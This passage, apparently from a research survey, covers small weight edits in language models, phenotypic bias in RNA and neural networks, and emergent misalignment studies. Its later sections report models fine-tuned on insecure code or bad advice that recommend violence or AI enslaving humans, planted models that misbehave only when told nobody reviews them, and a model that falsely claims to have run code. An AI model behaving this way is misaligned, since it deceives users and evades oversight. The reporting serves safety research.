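In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the smallest possible edit by number of weights, setting one of Llama-7B's nearly seven billion weights to zero. For comparison, they left that weight alone and removed 7,000 of the model's other largest weights. The table gives average accuracy on seven standard tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

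| Edit to Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| One "super weight" removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |

The super weight is important because of its position rather than its size, since some of the 7,000 weights were larger. It sits in an early layer, where it multiplies a value that is already unusually large and produces an enormous one. Skip connections carry this value through all the later layers, in the same place whatever the prompt.

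Without the super weight, the enormous value shrinks by 75% and the model starts to favour very common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. The edited model's top choice was "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues put the enormous value back by hand, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

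A weight picked at random would almost certainly not be a super weight, but Yu and colleagues can find one by running the model on a single prompt and looking for spikes in the values that enter and leave each layer's final matrix. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the experiment on five models, using the published positions, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them. Removing two of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights raised its perplexity from 13 to about 48,000 and lowered its accuracy on school science questions from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The largest weights in this model are about 0.83, so the edit had a length of at most 1.2. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per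 weight would have a length of about 107.

The larger OLMo-7B's perplexity rose by a similar amount, but its accuracy on the same questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to choose among a few fixed answers, so it may still do fairly well after losing the ability to write.

Subramanian and colleagues also removed the largest weights from five other models, saw no measurable effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. Their evidence for this is weak, because they chose the weights by size alone and did not look for the spikes that identify super weights. The result does confirm that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

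They then tried training only the largest weights in the two OLMo models, assuming that important weights would be good ones to adjust. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 random weights in the same layers of OLMo-1B raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, although they ran this comparison only once. A low-rank adapter on those layers reached 68.8%. The same training procedure can thus ruin or improve a model, depending on which few weights it changes.

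Some models divide parts of their layers into many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes a very small number of these experts as pivotal.

### Training 13 numbers

Breaking a model is easier than improving it, but improvements can also take very few trained numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed an adapter that can shrink to a single trainable number. To each weight matrix $W$ it adds the change

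$$\Delta W = U\Sigma R V^{\top}, \qquad R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the two directions in which $W$ stretches its inputs most, and each $P_i$ is a small random matrix. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share.

Training 13 such numbers with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%, and training just one added about four points. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of plain text. That is far too little to store a method for solving maths problems, so most of the ability must have been in the model already. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may mainly have changed the model's style, for example by encouraging longer answers.

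The size of the gain depends on the baseline. In a second experiment, which trained on harder problems, Morris and colleagues list the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 numbers. They took this baseline from another paper. The gain is therefore either 15 points or less than four. The difference may come from how each test prompted the model and read its answers. Answer format also accounted for much of the gain in Gan and Isola's GSM8K test.

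On six harder sets of maths problems, which leave more room for improvement, the average score was 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 numbers, 53.2% after training 196 and 55.2% after full fine-tuning. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights. The exact fraction is uncertain because the 40.3% and 55.2% scores also come from the other paper, and two of the six sets have only 30 and 40 questions.

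The training method also matters. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83% on GSM8K, and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues attribute this to how much the model has to absorb. In their reinforcement learning runs, the model wrote four answers to each problem and learned only whether each was right, which is at most four bits of information. A worked answer contains far more, including wording irrelevant to solving the problem, and supervised training pushes the model to imitate all of it.

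Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to the results of full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. All of these results are for maths.

The adapter acts on matrices throughout the network, so setting its 13 trained numbers changes billions of weights, and the total distance those weights move isn't necessarily small. The edit is small only in the amount of information needed to describe it.

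*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks and models. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. This seems to conflict with Sehanobish and Lovering's experiment, in which training 10,000 random adapter entries achieved almost nothing. The outcome evidently depends on the task, the model and the kind of parameter, as well as the number of parameters trained.

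*Bits That Count* (2026) measures the information that a model gains in training and can use on new examples. When the model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often bring out much of its best performance.

### The same push for every input

If a small edit only brings out an existing ability, it might do much the same thing to every input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested this idea on 18 models, with up to 27 billion weights, and 26 benchmarks. Seventeen of these were tasks with right answers, such as classifying text or answering exam questions. The other nine were behaviours:

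- four traits: answering in French, in bullet points, like a pirate or like a grumpy critic
- three transformations, such as copying the input or returning its last word
- two "maps", a letter cipher and a lookup table, whose rules are arbitrary.

They began with low-rank adapters. Let $z(x)$ be the list of values that enters a weight matrix for input $x$, and let $\mu$ be its average over many inputs. An adapter that changes the matrix by $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W z(x)$ to the output, which splits into two parts:

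$$\Delta W z(x) = \underbrace{\Delta W \mu}_{\text{shared by all inputs}} + \underbrace{\Delta W\,(z(x) - \mu)}_{\text{specific to this input}}$$

Suppose an adapter adds (10, 1) for one question and (10, −1) for another. The shared part is (10, 0), and the specific parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1).

Gröger and colleagues then ran each trained adapter with only its shared part, and again with that part removed. The table shows how much of the adapter's improvement over the base model remained in each case.

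| Benchmarks | Shared part only | Shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Maps | 74% | 26% |

The shared part alone usually produces most of the improvement. It isn't always necessary on the tasks, though, since the adapters kept 61% of their gain without it, and 84% and 75% with two other ways of removing it. Either part alone can apparently produce much of the improvement.

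A second line of evidence is less convincing. On the tasks, a trained adapter shifted the model's internal values in nearly the same direction for every input, with an average cosine of 0.91 to the shared direction. But an adapter with random weights scored 0.84. If the values entering a matrix have a large average, almost any fixed change to that matrix will push different inputs in similar directions. The tests that remove one part are better evidence because they measure the effect on behaviour.

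### Replacing an adapter with one vector per layer

Gröger and colleagues next trained the shared push directly. Their *shift adapter* adds one vector to each layer's output, the same for every input and token. For a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, it has about 40,000 trained numbers, compared with 9.2 million for a typical low-rank adapter.

Average accuracy across 18 models and 17 tasks was 0.620 for the base models, 0.746 with the shift adapter and 0.745 with a low-rank adapter of rank 8. Changing the rank from 1 to 64 changed the average by only 0.003, so a low rank does not indicate a weak edit. Rank-one adapters can even cause broad misalignment. Full fine-tuning reached 0.718 after only 500 training steps, so it may be able to do better.

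The argument that the model already had the ability is stronger for a shift adapter than for other kinds of fine-tuning. The adapter adds the same vector to every input, so if the model answers two new questions differently and correctly, the difference must come from its original weights. Gröger and colleagues borrow Aristotle's terms to say that the base model holds the expertise as "potentiality" and a constant shift turns it into "actuality".

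Some of the gains probably come from learning which answers a test accepts. Accuracy rose from 51% to 98.5% on sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 classes, but only from 51% to 54% on medical exam questions. A small edit can teach a model what kind of answer to give, but on this evidence it adds little medical knowledge. Learning what kind of answer to give may also explain why very small edits have undone safety training.

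Gröger and colleagues also used the shift adapter to compare a chosen change with a random one of the same size. They trained it to produce the four traits, then made the shift shorter or longer, or turned it towards a random direction at right angles to the original. The table's middle column shows how much the trait score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose above the base model's. The last column shows how far the model's internal values moved from the base model's, where 1 is the usual distance between the base model's own values for different prompts.

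| Change to the trained shift | Gain in trait score | Internal distance |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of its length | 0.015 | 0.91 |
| Half its length | 0.077 | 1.04 |
| None | 0.434 | 1.47 |
| Twice its length | 0.140 | 1.79 |
| Four times its length | −0.011 | 2.34 |
| Same length, random direction | −0.005 | 0.98 |

The random push was as long as the trained one but had almost no effect on the traits. Halving or doubling the length of the trained push removed most of its effect. At four times the trained length, the internal values were furthest from normal and the trait was gone, but the model was not back to normal, and other aspects of its behaviour may have changed a great deal. The experiment changed internal values rather than weights, so it is only an indirect guide to edits of the same length in weight space.

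Finding the right direction is hard without training. Researchers often steer a model by comparing its internal values on examples with and without some behaviour, then adding the difference. On the nine behaviours, the best of three such methods scored 0.17 on average, compared with 0.68 for the trained shift.

### Where the account is weakest

Lookup tables are the hardest case for the idea that fine-tuning selects existing abilities, because an arbitrary table contains facts that the model could not have learned before. In one test, the first letter of the input determined which of 26 unrelated words was the right answer. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on eight of the 26 letters. The adapted models answered 28% of questions about those letters correctly, but only 0.1% of questions about the others. By contrast, adapters trained on eight examples of a trait achieved 59% of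 the gain from 80 examples on new questions.

A constant push can therefore store new information as well as select existing abilities. With larger tables, shift adapters could hold about 200 entries before performance fell. So success on the training examples doesn't prove that a model already had an ability. The better test is whether it succeeds on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Low-rank adapters can store much more, and they store it differently. Even a rank-one adapter answered 95% of questions about a table of 500 entries. The specific part of an adapter becomes essential as the amount of new information grows. The shared part kept 76% of the gain for a table of 100 entries but only 14% for a table of 500.

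Gröger and colleagues also separated the act of looking something up in a table from the table's contents. They averaged 24 shift adapters, each trained on a different table. When they added only this average, the models behaved as if they had a table to consult and invented an entry in 98% of their answers. With the average in place, they then trained a second set of vectors on the contents of one table. When they added only the second set, the models wrote ordinary text. When they added both, the models returned entries from that table 99% of the time, which shows that an edit with no visible effect on its own can change what another edit does.

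How much a small edit can do also depends on how far pretraining has gone. Gröger and colleagues repeated their tests on saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training. After nine billion tokens, a low-rank adapter could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, while a shift adapter managed at most eight. The two became about equally good only after 105 billion tokens. At the earlier stage, the low-rank adapter did what no constant shift could, so fine-tuning sometimes does more than select an ability that is ready for use.

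The evidence for full fine-tuning is more limited. Full fine-tuning moved the models' internal values in a similarly uniform way, but Gröger and colleagues could not separate its shared and specific parts and test each. They did train full-rank changes to the matrices that an adapter would normally modify. For the traits, the shared part of these changes kept 69% of the gain, compared with 87% for low-rank adapters.

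### Finding the right push by chance

Gröger and colleagues also use this account to explain Gan and Isola's finding that many random weight changes improve large models. They propose that each ability has a region of internal states in which the model uses it, and that random noise sometimes moves the model into one of these regions. The wider the region, the more often this should happen. They measured width by changing the length and direction of the trained shifts. A shift typically kept at least half its effect when scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times its original length, and when turned by up to 50 degrees.

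To test the prediction, they made 300 noisy copies of each model at several noise levels, picked the 20 that did best on one set of questions, and tested those 20 on another set. On GSM8K, some of the chosen copies still beat the original for 12 of the 18 models, but on average only four of the 20 did. This fits Dufour and colleagues' finding that selected copies lose most of their advantage on new questions.

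For the nine behaviours, the search found improved copies in only eight models. Within those eight, wider regions tended to have more successes, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The search succeeded for none of the narrowest quarter of regions and for 17% of the widest quarter.

The correlation supports the idea, but geometry is a problem for it. Each layer of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 outputs 1,536 values, and in a space with that many dimensions, a random direction is almost always within five degrees of a right angle to any given direction. A purely random push would practically never come within 50 degrees of the trained shift. The explanation can work only if weight noise moves the internal values mostly in a few directions, or if a slight push the right way is enough for a small improvement. The experiments don't show whether either is true.

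### Using a limited edit to reveal a hidden behaviour

If a model already tends towards a behaviour, a smaller edit should be enough to bring it out. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* bases a test on this idea. The paper's five models with hidden traits misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, and ten standard methods of provoking bad behaviour failed to distinguish them from their controls.

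The researchers then trained each pair on 450 blatant examples of the hidden behaviour, allowing only a random fraction of the parameters to change. The model with the hidden behaviour learned it much more readily than its control when that fraction was in a middle range, usually 3% to 10%. With too few trainable parameters, neither model learned the behaviour, and with too many, both did.

The researchers also tried the method on behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code, but an extensive search by other researchers had found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. For the false claims about code, training 5% of an adapter's parameters produced 64% of the score from training all of them, compared with 0% for the other two behaviours.

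Comparing different behaviours is less controlled than comparing matched models, since some behaviours may be easier to teach. An auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it, and the researchers have not established how often the test misses a hidden behaviour or detects one that isn't there.

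## Why some behaviours are easier to reach than others

Phenotypic bias is the tendency of random variation to produce some phenotypes more often than others. If neural networks had a similar bias, a developer who trains a model towards one behaviour might end up with another that is easier to reach.

### A few shapes take up most sequences

RNA is again the clearest example. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) reports that half of all RNA sequences 55 letters long fold into fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes.

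The same imbalance appears in nature. In *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) used software to predict how RNA sequences fold, both for random sequences of 40 to 126 letters and for natural sequences of the same lengths from a large database. They grouped shapes with the same broad arrangement of stems. At 126 letters, about a trillion such groups are possible, but the natural sequences fell into only 68, all among the most common in the random sample. A group's frequency among random sequences also predicted its frequency in the database, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.95 depending on sequence length.

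Natural selection still matters, since a random sequence is unlikely to do anything useful in a cell. But selection can only act on the shapes that mutations produce, and most possible shapes almost never turn up. The comparison is imperfect because the same software folded both sets of sequences, and the database contains too many of the molecules that biologists study most, such as transfer RNA.

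### Why the common shapes are simple

Common shapes also tend to be simple. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, explain this with monkeys at keyboards. On a keyboard with $M$ keys, a monkey has one chance in $M^{1000}$ of typing "01" 500 times in a row. If a computer instead runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the monkey only needs to type a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times, and the chance rises to one in $M^{21}$. No such short program exists for a string of 1,000 characters with no pattern. Genes are more like the program than the printed text, because they produce a phenotype indirectly, through the rules of folding or growth.

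The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can calculate this length, so researchers estimate it by compressing the output, since regular patterns compress well. If $P(x)$ is the probability that a random input produces output $x$, and $\tilde K(x)$ is the estimated complexity of $x$, the bound in Dingle and colleagues' 2018 paper is

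$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on the output. For RNA of 55 letters, $a$ is 0.32, so ten more units of complexity reduce the highest possible probability about ninefold.

The bound can be derived by running every possible input through the map and counting how often each output appears. These counts let us give every output a code, with the shortest codes for the most common outputs, much as Morse code uses a single dot for E. An output with a probability of one in eight gets a code of about three bits. The code and the rules of the map together describe the output completely. If the rules are short, a common output therefore has a short description, so it cannot be complex.

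The argument applies only to maps with short, fixed rules, many more inputs than outputs, and a large number of outputs. It also fails for linear maps and for maps that produce many patterns like the digits of pi, which look random to compression software but come from a short program. Even when these conditions hold, the bound is only an upper limit, so a simple output can still be rare.

Bias doesn't always favour simple outputs. Dingle and colleagues built a map that multiplies a string of 32 binary digits by a fixed table of random numbers, each 1 or −1, and records only whether each result is negative. Over half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rest. The table contains 1,024 independent numbers, so the map's rules are too long for the argument to apply. A bias towards simple outputs appeared when each row of a table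 repeated the row above, shifted by one place, but only if the first row was simple.

Biomorphs illustrate one cause of the bias. They are stick figures that Richard Dawkins's computer program draws from nine whole-number genes. Eight genes set the lines, and the ninth sets how many times the figure branches. When the ninth gene is low, the program finishes drawing before it has used all the other genes. The unused genes can take any value without changing the figure, so many genotypes produce the same simple figure.

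Martin and colleagues drew all 46 million genotypes within a limited range and got nearly ten million different figures. About nine million of these figures came from only two genotypes each, but the number of genotypes per figure varied by a factor of more than a million. All the common figures were simple, though some simple figures were rare. The bias remained when the researchers fixed the ninth gene at its highest value, so unused genes are not the only cause. In simulations of evolution, a common figure could take over a population even though a rarer one was fitter.

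### From random genotypes to single mutations

A mutation starts from an existing genotype, so a bound for random genotypes doesn't directly apply to it. Dingle, Novev and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting phenotype transition probabilities via conditional algorithmic probability approximations*, derived a version for the probability that a single mutation changes phenotype $x$ into phenotype $y$:

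$$P(x \to y) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(y \mid x)-b}$$

Here $\tilde K(y \mid x)$ is the extra information that someone who already has $x$ would need to describe $y$. The researchers estimate it by compressing $x$ and $y$ together and subtracting the compressed size of $x$ alone. It is small if $y$ closely resembles $x$, but also if $y$ is very simple, however different it is from $x$.

To test the bound, they took the shape of a random 40-letter RNA, generated many other sequences with that shape, and changed one letter in each. They then used the complexity estimate to guess which of two resulting shapes was more likely. The guesses were right 86% of the time when they drew shapes in proportion to how often they occurred, and 79% when they drew every shape equally often. The complexity of the new shape alone was a poor predictor, so the starting shape mattered.

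The method is less reliable on more complicated maps. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on five, including models of the daily body clock and of how ringed seals' teeth grow. The expected bias appeared in all except perhaps a simplified model of protein folding, but the predictions rarely passed all three of the paper's accuracy tests.

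### Random weights and simple functions

Researchers call the link between a neural network's weights and the function it computes the *parameter–function map*. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis studied this map in small networks that take seven binary digits and output yes or no. When they drew the weights at random ten billion times, some functions came up again and again, and these were simple. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. If all of them were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice.

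That result is about untrained networks. Training rules out functions that don't fit the data, but a large network can usually fit the same data with many functions that give different answers to new questions. In 2021, Chris Mingard and colleagues investigated which of these functions training produces. They trained small classifiers many times and counted how often each set of answers to the test questions appeared. They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same answers. The two frequencies agreed closely across many orders of magnitude. They concluded that the parameter–function map is the main reason networks do well on new data, and that the details of the training method matter less.

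In 2025, Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of networks' bias towards simple functions by changing the spread of the random weights. Networks with a weaker bias did worse at learning simple patterns. This is better evidence that the bias matters than a correlation alone, although it again comes from small networks.

Other researchers think the training method matters more. In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein compared trained networks with random networks that happened to fit the same small sets of examples. Making the networks wider improved the trained ones but not the random ones, so the parameter–function map can't explain that improvement. Making them deeper harmed both similarly, which suggests that the map was responsible. The map may therefore explain the effects of some network features better than others.

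None of these experiments used a large language model. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode a lot, so the bound for single mutations is a closer comparison than the bound for random genotypes. If a similar bound holds for fine-tuning, new behaviours should be easy to reach when they closely resemble the old behaviour or are simple to describe.

### Narrow training with broad effects

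*Emergent misalignment* may be a case where the simple behaviour and the similar one differ. Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe this effect, which they first reported in February 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by recommending violence or claiming that AI should enslave humans.

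To measure this, the researchers asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. They therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. The models trained on insecure code still mostly refused openly harmful requests, so a loss of refusals doesn't explain the result.

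Edward Turner and colleagues produced stronger versions of the effect in 2025 by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that models trained on these datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and that the effect appeared in models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. A single rank-one adapter was enough to cause it. The largest matrices within each layer of a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model measure 5,120 by 13,824, so a rank-one adapter for one of them has only 18,944 trained numbers.

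OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's weights, so experiments with that model cannot show how far the edit moved them. The adapter experiments show that a very low-rank change can cause broad misalignment, but not whether a change without that side effect would have been larger or smaller. Answering that requires comparing two edits that teach the same task, one with the broad side effect and one without.

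### The smaller edit with the larger effect

Soligo, Turner and colleagues made such a pair in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). They wanted to know why a model that only needs to learn to give bad medical advice becomes misaligned in general, a result that surveyed experts had failed to predict. In the project's early results, a model trained on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to around 40% of general questions and bad advice on around 60% of medical ones.

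Training a model to misbehave only on medical questions was difficult. The researchers first mixed the bad medical advice with good advice from other fields, but the model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the examples were bad. Mixing removed the general misalignment only when the bad advice was cut to about one example in twelve, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

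They succeeded by penalizing changes in other fields directly. For the medical examples, GPT-4o wrote parallel questions and answers about subjects such as finance. Training then minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{other fields}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the bad medical advice, the KL term measures how far the model's predictions in other fields have moved from the original's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker one, the model sometimes seemed equally narrow, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. The penalty had merely kept the general misalignment too weak to see.

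The researchers compared narrow and general versions of three kinds of edit at layer 24 of a 48-layer model: a constant vector added to the layer's output, a rank-one adapter and a rank-32 adapter. The table summarizes the comparison.

| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to general questions | About 40% | 0% |
| Bad advice on medical questions | About 60% | Up to 65% |
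| Lowest loss on the training data | Lower | Higher |
| Length of edit that gives the lowest loss | Usually shorter | Usually longer |
| Rise in loss when noise is added | Slower | Faster |
| KL divergence from the original model | About twice as large | About half as large |

To compare lengths fairly, they multiplied each trained edit by a range of factors and measured the loss each time. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually did so with a shorter edit. They also tested how well each solution withstood noise by replacing the trained values $x$ with

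$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much of it to mix in. At any given level of noise, the loss of the narrow solution rose faster. When the researchers took a narrow model, removed the penalty and continued training, it went back to the general solution.

The smaller edit therefore produced the larger change in behaviour. A developer who compared only the lengths of the two edits would conclude that the broadly misaligned model was closer to the original. Both edits taught the same task to the same model at the same layer, so they provide a much clearer counterexample than unrelated fine-tuning runs would.

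Part of the difference in KL divergence comes directly from the method, because the penalty limited changes in other fields. But the general solution also had about twice the narrow solution's divergence on medical questions, where the penalty did not apply. The general solution seems to lie in a direction to which the model's outputs are unusually sensitive. If, for example, the general edit were 80% as long as the narrow one and produced twice the divergence, the outputs would be about three times as sensitive along its direction, by the formula for small edits.

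### Why training might favour the general solution

One possible reason is that a narrow model has to recognize when a question is medical as well as give bad advice. A mistake in recognition can raise the training loss a lot, because the loss is very high when a model gives the correct next token very little probability. Suppose a generally misaligned model gives the bad answer's next token a probability of 85% on every medical question. A narrow model gives it 90% on 99 questions out of 100, but mistakes the last one for a non-medical question and gives it 0.01%. The narrow model does better on 99 of the questions, but its average loss is 0.20, compared with 0.16 for the general one.

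This account is plausible but untested. Language models are usually good at telling whether a question is medical, and a narrow model could avoid serious mistakes by treating unclear questions as medical. The data may also contribute, because GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under instructions to be subtly misaligned, and a general tendency to be misaligned may be close to what generated the examples.

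Varying the size of the training steps doesn't seem to be enough to reach a narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, raising and lowering the step size in several patterns. No run was clearly better aligned than another with similar or higher training loss, and in most experiments broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They tried only a few patterns on one dataset, so other training methods might still find a narrow solution without a penalty.

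### How broad is the misalignment?

The change may spread less widely than the word "general" suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 822 real user prompts that could plausibly be answered harmfully. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal activations were from their average on the fine-tuning data. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was almost zero.

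That figure overstates the correlation for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest. In the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, and such prompts may give the model more opportunity to answer harmfully. But that tendency did not appear for insecure code, where distance still predicted harm.

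The format of the data matters too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. Betley and colleagues had found that models trained on insecure code misbehaved more when asked to answer in the form of code.

These results also challenge one part of Soligo and colleagues' account. They report that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets moves a model's internal values in the same general direction of misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, whose directions had an average cosine of 0.77. But the average for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, so those directions were unrelated. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction from it increased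 them to 15.3%. There may be several easily reached kinds of misalignment rather than one.

The comparison between the general and narrow solutions still holds. If a model trained on medical advice misbehaves on many unrelated questions, it has changed more than one that misbehaves only on medical questions, even if the misbehaviour fades as questions become less like the training data.

### What the misalignment rate measures

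Most studies of emergent misalignment ask a model a few dozen questions at most and have another model judge the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different rules for what counts as misaligned. The measured misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference of a few points between two studies may therefore not reflect any difference between the models.

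The wording of the questions can matter even more. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which left the meaning largely unchanged. On a harm scale from 0 to 100, the average spread between versions of the same question was 52 to 74 points, depending on the model.

A damaged model can also look like a misaligned one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that a judge may count meaningless text as misaligned, so the measured rate of misalignment can rise because the model writes less fluently. The paper follows the usual practice of also scoring each answer for coherence and counting only those that score at least 50 out of 100. This filter removes nonsense, but not fluent answers that are bad because the model has lost knowledge or part of its earlier safety training.

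Some of the effect may come from training on unusual data of any kind. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion weights on unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for badly played music, and found that 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from a public forum and found that both the most popular and the most unpopular answers led to broad misalignment, though the unpopular ones caused more. A misalignment rate of 5% after harmful training is therefore weak evidence that the harmful content caused it, but a rate of 40% is much harder to explain by unusual data alone.

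*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* is the most thorough attempt to separate these possibilities. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets with the same recipe, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test items from the same field as the training data and tested the models' abilities separately. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these hardly changed.

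Misalignment rose by between 0.001 and 0.565 of the maximum possible increase, depending on the model. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost 6.7 percentage points on the ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability. Llama-3.3-70B lost only 1.7 points, yet its misalignment rose by 0.306, so lost ability, at least as these tests measure it, seems unlikely to explain most of the effect in that model.

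The two newest models changed least, but this is not yet good evidence that newer models are safer to fine-tune. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, has an unusual design, so the adapter did not modify most of the components that pass information between tokens. This may be why the model barely changed. The study also included only one training run for each combination of model and dataset.

The standard eight questions measured overall misalignment fairly well (their rank correlation with the broader measure was 0.84), but they were worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18. A rate of zero on a few questions, like the narrow solution's, is therefore not proof that nothing else changed.

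### Testing the analogy with phenotypic bias

The link between emergent misalignment and phenotypic bias is, for now, an analogy. Phenotypic bias is about how many genotypes produce each phenotype, or how often random mutations lead to it. Soligo and colleagues compared edits found by training, but did not count the possible edits that lead to each kind of behaviour.

Their findings also combine two explanations that biologists treat separately. The general solution's lower loss is more like higher fitness, since training selects for low loss. Its resistance to noise is closer to phenotypic bias, because it suggests that more of the nearby edits work equally well. Training might favour the general solution only because it fits the data better, even if there were more narrow solutions.

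A small difference in resistance to noise could still mean that there are far more solutions of one kind than the other. The simplest of the three edits, a constant vector, would have 5,120 trained numbers in a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. If the region of good general solutions were 1% wider in every direction than the region of narrow ones, its volume would be $1.01^{5120}$, or about $10^{22}$, times as large. But a noise test around a single solution doesn't measure the whole region, and there may be many separate regions of each kind.

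A direct test would randomly sample edits with the same length and the same loss on the medical data, then count how many are general and how many are narrow. Sampling from all possible edits would almost never find one that fits the data, so researchers would need a method that moves randomly among edits that already fit. They could try it first on the constant vector, which has the fewest numbers to vary. If general solutions greatly outnumbered narrow ones, the term phenotypic bias would apply literally. Researchers could then repeat fine-tuning many times without the penalty and check whether it finds general and narrow solutions in about the same proportions as the sampling did. Mingard and colleagues made this kind of comparison for small classifiers.

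To test whether simpler behaviours are easier to reach, researchers would need to estimate, before any fine-tuning, how much extra information it takes to describe each possible new behaviour given the original model. They could then check whether, among behaviours that fit the data equally well, training more often reaches those with shorter descriptions. Compression can be used to estimate description length for RNA shapes because they are short strings of symbols, but there is no agreed way to write down a language model's behaviour in such a form.

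## Editing single facts and removing knowledge

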